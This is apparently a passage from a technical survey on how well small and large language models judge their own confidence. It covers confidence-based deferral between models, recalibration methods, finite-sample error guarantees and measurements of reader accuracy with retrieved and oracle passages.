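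The rule is awkward to use because it requires knowing the large model's chance of success before running that model. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a separate model on labelled examples to predict the difference between the two models' chances of success, and it did better than confidence alone in the situations where confidence fails. Training it requires running both models on the training questions.

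### Comparison with random deferral

Sending random questions to a better model also raises accuracy on average, so a threshold should do better than deferring the same number of questions at random. In the example, deferring a random 15% of questions would give 72.0 + 0.15 × 7.1 = 73.1%. The threshold gives 76.5%, so the score contributes 3.4 points.

Dong and colleagues turn this into an identity for the decision whether to search, and it holds equally for the choice between two models. For each question, let D be 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the system defers the question and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold raises accuracy by the mean of S × D. Random deferral ignores D, so it raises accuracy by the mean of S times the mean of D. Subtracting gives

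accuracy with the threshold − accuracy with random deferral = mean(S × D) − mean(S) × mean(D) = Cov(S, D).

In the example, this is 0.045 − 0.15 × 0.071 = 0.034. A score is useful for deferral only to the extent that the decisions based on it vary with D. Even if a score perfectly identifies the small model's errors, the covariance between those decisions and D can be near zero if the large model makes the same errors.

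Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, splits the same 3.4 points into two parts. The small model is wrong on 80% of the deferred questions and 28% of all questions, which contributes 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.28) = 7.8 points. The large model is right on 50% of the deferred questions and 79.1% of all questions, which contributes 0.15 × (0.50 − 0.791) = −4.4 points. The large model is also less accurate on low-confidence questions, which removes more than half of the 7.8-point benefit.

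Chen also derives a best case, in which the score ranks all of the small model's errors below all of its right answers. (The paper calls this perfect calibration, but the proof requires perfect ranking.) For the same accuracy, deferring by threshold would then take only 1 − 72.0/79.1, or 9%, as many large-model calls as random deferral. The calculation assumes that the large model is as accurate on the small model's errors as it is overall. In the example, it would have to correct about 221 of the small model's 280 errors but fail on about 150 of the 720 questions that the small model gets right. This is unlikely because, across 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks, Chen measured an average correlation between errors of 0.46, and 0.53 for models from the same family.

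*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated marking in education, gives two conditions for deferral to help. Low-confidence cases must be harder for the small model, and the large model must do better on them than the small one did. The second condition alone is enough to raise accuracy above the small model's. Confidence-based deferral beats random deferral only if the large model's accuracy advantage is larger on the deferred questions than on all questions.

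### The most that a free choice can add

Suppose that large-model calls are free and that someone who knows which answers are correct picks the better answer to every question. The result is right whenever at least one model is right, so its accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus the rescue rate, or equivalently the large model's accuracy plus the harm rate. This exceeds the better model's accuracy by the smaller of the two rates.

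Dong and colleagues prove this for the choice between answering closed-book and answering with retrieved passages. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, retrieving five passages from a Wikipedia index changed 14.7% of answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong, so a perfect choice could add 13.2 points over always retrieving. When the passages came from small pools that usually contained the answer, retrieval made only 3.7% of answers wrong, so always retrieving was within 3.7 points of a perfect choice.

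In the worked example, the two models' accuracies determine only the difference between the rescue rate and the harm rate, which is 7.1 points. If the rescue rate is 9.1% and the harm rate is 2%, the best possible combination of the models is 81.1% accurate. If the large model is right on every question the small model gets right, no method of choosing between them can be more accurate than always using the large model. Chen derives the same limit from the questions that every model gets wrong. A method that selects one of the models' answers cannot be right on those questions, which make up 18.9% of the total when the rates are 9.1% and 2%.

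This limit applies to a comparison with the better model alone, which assumes that the operator can afford to run it on every question. When the budget allows only 150 large-model calls, the alternative is random deferral, which is 73.1% accurate, and the threshold adds 3.4 points even if the harm rate is zero. The threshold can therefore save calls even when the large model makes no errors that the small one avoids, but it can exceed the large model's accuracy only when such errors exist.

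### Why recalibration leaves the trade-off unchanged

As the example of ten answers showed, a recalibration that preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged. The achievable pairs of coverage and error stay the same too, which Shen proves in three steps:

1. A threshold τ keeps every answer whose confidence c is at least τ.
2. Let g be a strictly increasing function that replaces c with g(c). Then g(c) ≥ g(τ) exactly when c ≥ τ, so the threshold g(τ) on the new scale keeps the same answers as τ on the old one. Any threshold on the new scale likewise has an equivalent on the old scale.
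3. Coverage and error depend only on which answers the system keeps, so both scales offer the same pairs.

Isotonic regression, a common method of recalibration, is not strictly increasing. It fits a step function, which gives many answers the same new score. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so some of the original trade-offs are no longer available.

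One common form of temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T, can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the options for one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the options for another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. With T = 0.5, the method squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second answer now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot note that such changes can improve the ranking slightly. Larger improvements need new information about each answer. In retrieval-based question answering, adding context confidence to the model's answer confidence could provide some, since it may separate answers that the model scores alike.

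### What temperature scaling cannot repair

When a model states its confidence c as a single number, as in Shen's experiments, there are no option probabilities to rescale. Temperature scaling instead divides the log-odds of c, log(c / (1 − c)), by T and converts the result back to a probability.

Temperature scaling can't fully calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half of the time. It divides the log-odds of each confidence by a positive temperature T. Confidences above 0.5 have positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the new confidences are also above 0.5. At T = 10, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.555, and at T = 100 it becomes 0.505. The average confidence therefore stays above 0.5 while accuracy stays below it. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it is always greater than 0.5 minus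 the accuracy.

Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At that accuracy, temperature scaling cannot reduce the ECE below 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283 after the best temperature scaling. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can move them below zero, and it reduced the ECE to 0.060. But the model's AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, and Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The new confidences matched the model's accuracy fairly well but were useless for choosing which answers to keep.

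The floor of one half applies only when a model states its confidence as a single number. When it gives probabilities for K options, a high temperature moves them all towards 1/K without changing the chosen answer, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* explains (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026). With four options, the top probability can fall towards 0.25, so it can be lowered to match the accuracy of a model that is right 40% of the time.

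### An error guarantee from a finite sample

A calibrated score still doesn't guarantee an error rate. To get a guarantee, an operator can fix a threshold, run the model on a sample of questions with known answers, and count the errors, k, among the n answers above the threshold. If the questions are drawn independently from the same source as those the system will serve, each answer above the threshold is wrong with the same unknown probability R, and k follows a binomial distribution.

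The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the highest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least 5%. If R were above the limit, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so R is at or below the limit for at least 95% of samples. With no errors, the limit U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 3.0% for 100 answers. For other values of k, *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) proves that the limit is the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute. The small model's 60 errors on 600 high-confidence questions give a limit of about 12%.

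The guarantee weakens if the operator tries many thresholds and keeps the best, because that threshold may have done well by luck. Shen's correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 200 answers, no errors and 20 candidate thresholds, the limit rises from 1.5% to 3.0%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) searches by repeated halving and divides the 5% only by the number of steps, which is 8 for a sample of 200. But each threshold in that search depends on the errors at the previous one, so the search could have reached any of a much larger number of thresholds. Shen's correction therefore seems safer.

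Small samples make strict limits hard to meet. With 200 questions per task, Shen could guarantee an error rate of at most 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, and at most 10% for none. On a test of school science questions, Qwen2.5 14B got 8.1% of the answers it kept wrong. But a similar rate, 16 errors in 200 answers, gives an upper limit of about 12%, even without a correction for multiple thresholds. Guaranteeing at most 1% would take 299 answers with no errors. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee, which covers the average error over repeated samples. Its limit still can't go below 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of questions, so a 1% limit takes at least 99 questions.

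The same method can cover a system with two models. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson limit still holds for a system that routes questions, as long as its thresholds are fixed in advance. The limit holds because the scores and fixed thresholds fully determine each question's route. The operator counts errors in the final answers, whichever route produced them.

For the reliability gap, a relative guarantee may be more useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) limits the share of questions that the small model keeps and gets wrong but the large one would have got right. The accuracy lost by not using the large model everywhere can't exceed this share, and it can be lower because the small model may also correctly answer some questions that the large one would have got wrong. Estimating the share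 requires both models' answers to the calibration questions, but this guarantee doesn't penalise the small model for questions that neither can answer.

All of these guarantees depend on the calibration questions resembling the questions the model will actually be asked. When Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error limit on science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models he tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

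## Tests of models' confidence in their own answers, by size

A small model's answer with a stated confidence of 90% is usually less likely to be right than a larger model's answer with the same stated confidence. Small models' stated confidence is about as high as larger models', but many more of their answers are wrong. The clearest measurements come from Shen, who tested eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Those tests used no retrieval, and adding retrieved passages to the prompt changes both accuracy and confidence.

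### Stated confidence without retrieval

Shen tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and stated its confidence. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92% over 25,168 predictions, yet the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Larger models are better calibrated mainly because their accuracy is higher and therefore closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changes with size.

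| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
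| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

If a model's confidence is higher than its accuracy at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On TruthfulQA, this gives an average confidence of about 0.86 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.91 for the largest. Their average confidence is similar, but the largest model is right 56 percentage points more often. The 7B and 14B models differ in accuracy by only 9 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on ARC-Challenge.

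Platt scaling reduces the 0.5B model's ECE on ARC-Challenge to 0.022. Because the model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the correction has to move nearly all the confidence scores close to 0.34, the model's overall accuracy. The corrected model would rarely, if ever, report 90% confidence, so its disadvantage at high confidence would be low coverage instead of low accuracy.

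Each model also needs its own correction. For the 14 combinations of model and test where temperature scaling was feasible, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them and 0.155 with one per test. A separate temperature for each model on each test reduced it to 0.072. An operator who replaces a small model with a larger one therefore can't assume that the old confidence threshold still corresponds to the same accuracy.

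Discrimination improves less reliably with size. Models under 2 billion parameters have AUROCs near 0.5, and the 14B Qwen model reaches 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B is an exception on the science questions. It answers 89.2% of them correctly, but its AUROC of 0.509 is not clearly better than chance, because the margin of error with 137 wrong answers is about 0.05. On TruthfulQA, it has the highest AUROC of the eleven models.

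The wording of the prompt also affects AUROC. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA, their AUROCs were all between 0.54 and 0.58. One of them, Qwen2.5 14B, had scored 0.629 with the original wording, so some of the larger model's apparent advantage came from the prompt.

Dropping low-confidence answers reduced the error rate only slightly in two of the three cases that met Shen's guarantee of at most 20% errors. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 14B kept 99.8% of its answers, and its error rate fell from 8.2% to 8.1%. The 7B model kept 93.3%, and its error rate fell from 12.1% to 10.8%. The error rate fell most on TruthfulQA, from 21.5% to 14.2%, where the 14B model kept 43.6% of its answers. Gemma 3 12B did not meet the guarantee on ARC-Challenge, although it was slightly more accurate there than Qwen2.5 7B. It may have made more errors on the 200 questions that Shen used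 to set the confidence threshold.

Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the TruthfulQA version he used, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shuffling the options reduced that score to 24.8%. Earlier results on the same version may overstate the accuracy of models that favour the first option.

The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether much larger models are also overconfident. Older evidence suggests that they are. In *Chinese SafetyQA*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked models to give short answers to questions about Chinese law, ethics and safety, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among answers with a stated confidence above 50, accuracy was lower than confidence for every model tested, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

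Overconfidence also made the models worse at deciding when to search. Tan and colleagues compared searching for every question with letting the model search only when it judged its own knowledge insufficient. Letting the model decide helped much less, which they attribute to models requesting a search far less often than they were wrong. Searching for every question raised accuracy more for small models such as Qwen2.5 3B than for Qwen2.5 72B.

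### Option probabilities with helpful and irrelevant passages

A model's confidence should rise when the passages in its prompt support an answer and fall when they don't. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions with nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to the options, so the results don't depend on the model's ability to state its confidence as a number.

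The researchers chose the passages themselves instead of running a search. A helpful passage was the dataset's own explanation of the correct answer, and the irrelevant condition used three explanations written for other questions. They measured adaptive calibration error (ACE), which resembles ECE but puts an equal number of answers in each group. These are the results for three models on the 2,206 questions from MedMCQA, with the passages placed before the question:

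| Reader | Passages | Accuracy | Average confidence | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | None | 51.5% | about 57% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | Helpful | 86.1% | about 96% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | Irrelevant | 51.8% | about 85% | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 49.2% | about 61% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Helpful | 89.5% | about 81% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Irrelevant | 47.3% | about 59% | 11.9 |
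| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 60.5% | about 63% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Helpful | 90.0% | about 81% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Irrelevant | 45.7% | about 66% | 20.4 |

(The paper reports average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those two averages by accuracy gives the column above.)

With a helpful passage, Phi-3.5 is overconfident by about 10 points, while the larger Qwen2.5 72B is underconfident by about 9. At 90% confidence, Phi-3.5's answers are therefore correct less than 90% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B's are probably correct more often than that.

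Compared with no passages, irrelevant passages leave Phi-3.5's accuracy unchanged but raise its average confidence from 57% to 85%. This is a serious problem for a system that uses the reader's confidence to detect failed searches, because a failed search makes this reader more confident.

Larger models aren't reliably better calibrated. With a helpful passage, the 14B and 72B Qwen models are nearly identical in accuracy and average confidence. With irrelevant passages, the 72B model is slightly more confident than the 14B model and slightly less accurate. Irrelevant passages lower the 72B model's accuracy by 15 points compared with answering from memory, and the 14B model's by 2. The 72B model's calibration error with these passages is also higher than the 14B model's in all three positions tested, though in one of them the difference is only about a point.

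Ozaki and colleagues write that supporting passages improve calibration for both Phi and Qwen, but on MedMCQA their figures show this only for the 14B model. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59.0% without passages to 20.9% with the correct explanation in the prompt, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt format may have failed for that model, so its confidence scores are weak evidence of how size affects calibration. The researchers compressed the largest models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have affected the models' probabilities.

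### Above and below one threshold

Average confidence can't show how accurate a reader is at a particular level. Kamthan comes closer by splitting the answers of three readers at a confidence of 0.6, with retrieval on. His system starts with five passages, and if confidence is below 0.6 it adds five more and tries again, for up to three rounds. Confidence has three parts:

confidence = 0.70 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread.

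Certainty is the reader's average token probability or, where the service hides it, the share of three sampled answers that agree. Similarity compares the answer with the passages as vectors. Spread is the variance of the reranker's scores, which is high when the reranker separates good passages clearly from bad ones. Each test had 200 questions:

| Reader | Dataset | Exact match at 0.6 or above | Exact match below 0.6 | AUROC |
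|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | HotpotQA | 34.7% of 199 | 0% of 1 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HotpotQA | 51.6% of 155 | 22.2% of 45 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku | HotpotQA | 36.5% of 181 | 0% of 19 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku | TriviaQA | 57.6% of 139 | 0% of 61 | 0.733 |

High-confidence answers were more accurate than low-confidence ones for every reader model, but the comparison is meaningless for Qwen because only one of its answers fell below the confidence threshold. On HotpotQA, Llama's high-confidence answers were correct 17 percentage points more often than Qwen's. This suggests a gap in reliability, but both models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show how small models compare with large ones.

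The threshold also isn't equivalent across readers, because Kamthan measured certainty by token probabilities for Qwen and by agreement between samples for the other two. If two of three samples agree, certainty contributes 0.47 and the other two parts of the score add at most 0.11, for a total of at most 0.58. So if the experiments used the published weights, a Llama or Haiku answer could reach 0.6 only when all three samples agreed. Qwen needed an average token probability between 0.70 and 0.86, depending on the other two parts, and nearly always reached it.

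Haiku's score of zero on 61 low-confidence TriviaQA answers may also overstate how well low confidence predicts wrong answers. Haiku tends to add extra words, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. If the system also compared samples word for word to measure confidence, differences in wording could cause both the low confidence and some of the apparent errors.

Certainty alone ranked answers better than the combined three-part score in all four tests, with the largest difference in AUROC for Haiku on HotpotQA (0.769 against 0.682). The spread of the reranker's scores did not improve the confidence score with these weights, though information about the search could still do so in principle.

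Neither Kamthan nor Ozaki and colleagues compare small and large readers at equal answer confidence, with retrieval on and confidence measured the same way. Such a test would need several models from one family and enough questions at each level of confidence. Ozaki and colleagues collected option probabilities for the two Qwen models, which would allow a version of this test. Their paper plots how such probabilities are distributed for right and wrong answers but doesn't compare the two models' accuracy at each level of confidence.

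### When the passages are wrong or useless

More recent work examines which kinds of passages cause overconfidence, but mostly in models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the number of useful and useless passages in the prompt. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, and measured confidence both as the models stated it and by agreement among 16 sampled answers.

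They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. These are the results on RGB, a dataset built for testing retrieval-based systems:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, agreement | Llama, stated | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
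| 10 useless | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 useful, 9 useless | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 1 useful, 19 useless | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

One useful passage greatly lowers the Brier score for agreement, even among 19 useless ones. Zhou and colleagues call the models "extremely well-calibrated" in this setting. But the Brier score also improves when a reader gets more answers right. A reader that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.97 has a Brier score of 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, about the same as Llama's, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The scores show that confidence is appropriate on average when the passages contain the answer, but not that the reader can detect its own mistakes.

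When all ten passages were useless, the models became strongly overconfident. Their accuracy fell even on questions they could answer reliably from memory. They also refused to answer many questions they would otherwise have got right. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of the Brier scores, so the second row of the table covers only the questions the models answered. A refusal is useful to a system that can defer the question, but it loses a correct answer if the small model would have been right without the search.

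Contradictory passages are probably more dangerous than useless ones. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the correct answer, then added two that supported a wrong one. ECE rose and AUROC fell. The models chose one of the conflicting answers and, on average, stated about as much confidence in it as they had without the conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, so they may be more persuasive than conflicting text from a real search.

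Adding merely irrelevant passages to a passage with the correct answer instead raised average confidence, and AUROC fell. This resembles what happened to Phi-3.5 in the medical tests, although the two studies measured confidence differently. A longer prompt may make some models more confident even when the extra text is irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues also tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with real searches that returned three Wikipedia passages. Average ECE over four datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. Qwen2.5 7B had an average ECE of 0.44 with BM25, much higher than the 0.04 and 0.21 that Shen measured for it. Retrieval may not explain the whole difference, because Shen used multiple-choice questions and Liu and colleagues mostly used questions with open answers. Discrimination was better in some of the retrieval tests. On Natural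 Questions with BM25, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with about 0.58 in both of Shen's tests. Its stated confidence was far too high but still moderately useful for choosing which answers to check.

Models can be even more overconfident on questions that require several facts. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. On three-step questions about films, GPT-3.5 was right 17.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.821, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.242 on the same questions.

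Ren and colleagues reduced the overconfidence without training. After the model answered, they asked it to answer again assuming the retrieved facts were poor, and a third time assuming it had used them badly. They based confidence on how many of the three answers agreed. For GPT-3.5 on the three-step film questions, ECE fell to 0.055, but accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 89.6%. That gain is so large that the original prompt was probably a poor baseline, and much of the improvement in ECE must have come from the additional right answers. The method also takes several model calls per question, which reduces the savings from using a small model.

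### Training models to state better confidence

Training can make the stated confidence of models of different sizes more comparable. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They then tested both models on other maths problems and on different kinds of questions, including TriviaQA. *CALIBER* does not mention retrieval in these tests.

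Each model states its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. The reward for the first number depends on how close it is to the share of several attempts at the same problem that turn out right. The second number is compared with the outcome of the particular answer, 1 or 0. In both cases the penalty is the squared difference. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

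q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best strategy is therefore to state the true probability. A separate reward for right answers prevents the model from collecting an easy reward by answering badly and stating low confidence.

The table compares CALIBER with the same models before this training and with models that received a reward only for right answers. The confidence scores are those stated after answering:

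| Model | Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before | 0.208 | 0.644 | 62.9% | 0.276 | 0.763 |
| 7B | Accuracy reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 64.5% | 0.317 | 0.674 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 30B | Before | 0.137 | 0.609 | 52.6% | 0.298 | 0.597 |
| 30B | Accuracy reward only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 57.4% | 0.418 | 0.509 |
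| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |

After CALIBER training, the two models are about equally well calibrated on maths and fairly close on TriviaQA. They also become better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which recalibration after the fact could not have achieved. Rewarding only right answers raises accuracy but reduces AUROC, which measures this ability, almost to chance on maths at both sizes and on TriviaQA for the 30B model.

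The maths scores may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the best version of each model. They did not use TriviaQA for that choice. The comparison of sizes is also weaker than it appears, because the 30B model builds on North Mini Code, whose name suggests it was designed for programming, and it answers fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than the 7B model.

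Much of the improvement came from rewarding accurate confidence in any form, and simpler methods achieved some of it. One method uses a single confidence estimate, given after the answer, and compares it with the outcome. This reduced TriviaQA ECE to 0.161 for the 7B model and 0.144 for the 30B model. Another method compares the same kind of estimate with the share of attempts that were right. It produced the highest AUROCs on TriviaQA, 0.840 and 0.868, but its calibration was worse than CALIBER's. It might therefore be better for deferral, where the ranking of answers matters more than the exact confidence values.

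Training helped least with facts that the models had not learned. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, both models answered only about 5% correctly after training. Before training, the 30B model was right 3.6% of the time with an ECE of 0.887, so its average confidence was at most about 92%. The same calculation gives at most 77% for the 7B model, so the larger model was more confident in its wrong answers. CALIBER roughly halved both figures, to about 45% and 35%, still far above the models' accuracy. Retrieval can help most with obscure facts, but a system that searches only when the model's reported confidence is low would still skip many of the searches it needs.

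Liu and colleagues trained models with passages in the prompt instead. Their method, NOVA, fine-tunes a model on about 2,000 HotpotQA examples in which it first judges whether each passage is useful, then answers and states its confidence. They selected examples that follow three rules. The model should ignore irrelevant passages and answer from memory when no passage helps. It should also answer from memory when passages contradict each other, because it can't tell which one is correct. They report that this improved ECE by 10.9% on the type of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others.

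The rule for contradictory passages seems better suited to large models than to small ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B did so poorly in Pandey's closed-book tests that a model like it would usually have to report very low confidence when two passages disagreed. It might do better to judge which passage is more credible, or to defer the question. Liu and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which have more knowledge to fall back on.

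## Tests that give the reader a passage containing the answer

A small reader can match a large one at high context confidence only if it can find the answer in a good passage. To test this ability separately from the search, researchers give the reader an oracle passage, which they know contains the correct answer. For models under 2 billion parameters, published success rates range from 0% to 96%. Most of this variation seems to come from how the studies chose the passages and marked the answers.

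### Small readers that fail

The most pessimistic results come from Pandey, who drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and searched a collection of 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. For 756 of the 1,000 questions, a passage in the collection contained the reference answer, and Pandey placed that passage first in the prompt. Pandey tested four models this way and a fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, only with ordinary search results.

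Pandey first ran each model closed-book and called a question "known" if the answer was an exact match and "unknown" if it wasn't. Closed-book accuracy is therefore 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones. These are the exact-match scores with passages:

| Reader | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, oracle passage | Known, ordinary search | Known, oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
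| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

(SmolLM2 knew only 11 of the 756 answers, so its last two figures mean little.)

Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model fails on 85% of unknown questions. It also loses 42% of the answers that it gave correctly from memory. The split exaggerates both effects, since a score of 100% can only fall and a score of 0% can only rise, so the net change is more informative. The 7B percentages fit 166 known and 590 unknown questions. The oracle passage turned 86 wrong answers into right ones and 69 right answers into wrong ones, which is a rescue rate of 11.4% and a harm rate of 9.1%. Total accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Pandey reports a gain of 4.2 points, but that calculation uses the share of known questions among all 1,000. (Counts worked out this way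 for all four models add up to exactly the 2,588 failures in the paper.)

A program sorted those failures by type. The largest group, answers with no meaningful overlap with the passage, makes up 61% of failures at 7B, 73% at 3B, 64% at 1.5B and all of them at 360M. For example, the 3B model called the Jutland Peninsula "a large body of water" when asked which country it is in. Refusals account for 24% of failures at 7B, 7% at 3B and 20% at 1.5B. Sometimes the reader copied the wrong name from the passage, such as Liam Neeson for the director of *Schindler's List*. Another 7 to 8% of failures are correct answers in a form that exact match rejects.

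### Small readers that succeed

Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Flan-T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, a sixth as many as SmolLM2, in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*. Given a passage containing the answer, it answered 78.1% of questions correctly, far better than SmolLM2 did two years later.

Maekawa and colleagues built their 14,837 questions from single facts, such as where the novelist Ellen Litman studied. They picked the passage that best supported each fact using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. GPT-3.5 then wrote most of the questions and had to be able to answer them from the passage. The passages average only 214 characters, so they contain few wrong names to choose from. Small readers still made more mistakes than large ones, often by picking the name that appeared nearest to words from the question. For example, one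 passage describes Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley, but when asked for Charles Wesley's mother, Flan-T5-small answered "Mary White".

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) allows a closer comparison with Pandey's results because it uses the same Qwen2.5 family. The passages came with the Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets. The success rate fell from 95.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 92.3% at 7 billion and 91.8% at 72 billion.

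For these percentages, a model succeeded on a question if it gave the correct answer an average probability above 5% per token, even if it would have written something else, so they aren't accuracy in the usual sense. The 1.5B model succeeded on 53.6% of questions closed-book by this rule, but its exact-match score in Pandey's closed-book test was 9.0%.

A second measure in the same paper avoids the threshold. Let S be the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the correct answer, so that a lower S means less uncertainty. The measure is the share of this uncertainty that the passage removes:

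(S without passage − S with passage) / S without passage.

If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.1 to 0.8, S (the negative natural log of that probability) falls from 2.30 to 0.22, and the share of S removed is 0.90. The average share was 0.864 for the 1.5B and 7B models and 0.868 for the 72B model. By this measure, the passages helped the smallest model about as much as the largest, though a model can give the right answer a high probability without ranking it first.

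### Why the results disagree

The main cause is most likely the choice of passages. Pandey's program looked only for the answer string, and a passage can contain "Denmark" without locating Jutland. The paper's search results suggest that this happened often. The oracle found a passage with the answer string for 756 of the 1,000 questions, but dense search had one in its top 20 results for only about 344. So for more than half of the oracle questions, dense search put no such passage in its top 20, where a passage that answered the question would usually appear. HotpotQA adds to the problem because some of its answers are "yes" or "no" and many of its questions need facts from two passages.

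Joren and colleagues measured how well string matching identifies texts that are sufficient to answer a question. In their 115 hand-labelled cases, 87% of the texts that contained the reference answer were sufficient. The figure is probably much lower when a program selects passages only by checking for the answer string. Insufficient passages would also explain many of the errors, since a response that the text does not give the answer may be correct.

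Some of Pandey's evidence suggests that poor oracle passages are not the explanation. Removing the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores changed accuracy by at most 1 point, although this would also happen if most of the remaining passages were weak. A pilot test provides stronger evidence. For about 70 questions, dense search had found a passage containing the answer string, so these passages were probably relevant. The 3B model answered 26 of those questions correctly closed-book but only 19 with the passages. The sample is small, but poor oracle passages can't explain the drop.

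Exact-match scoring explains part of the gap. When Pandey also accepted wordy and partial answers, the 7B model's score on unknown questions rose from 14.6% to about 21%. But this correction restores fewer than ten of the 69 known answers that the model lost, because roughly 38 of its about 40 to 46 wordy and partial answers were on unknown questions.

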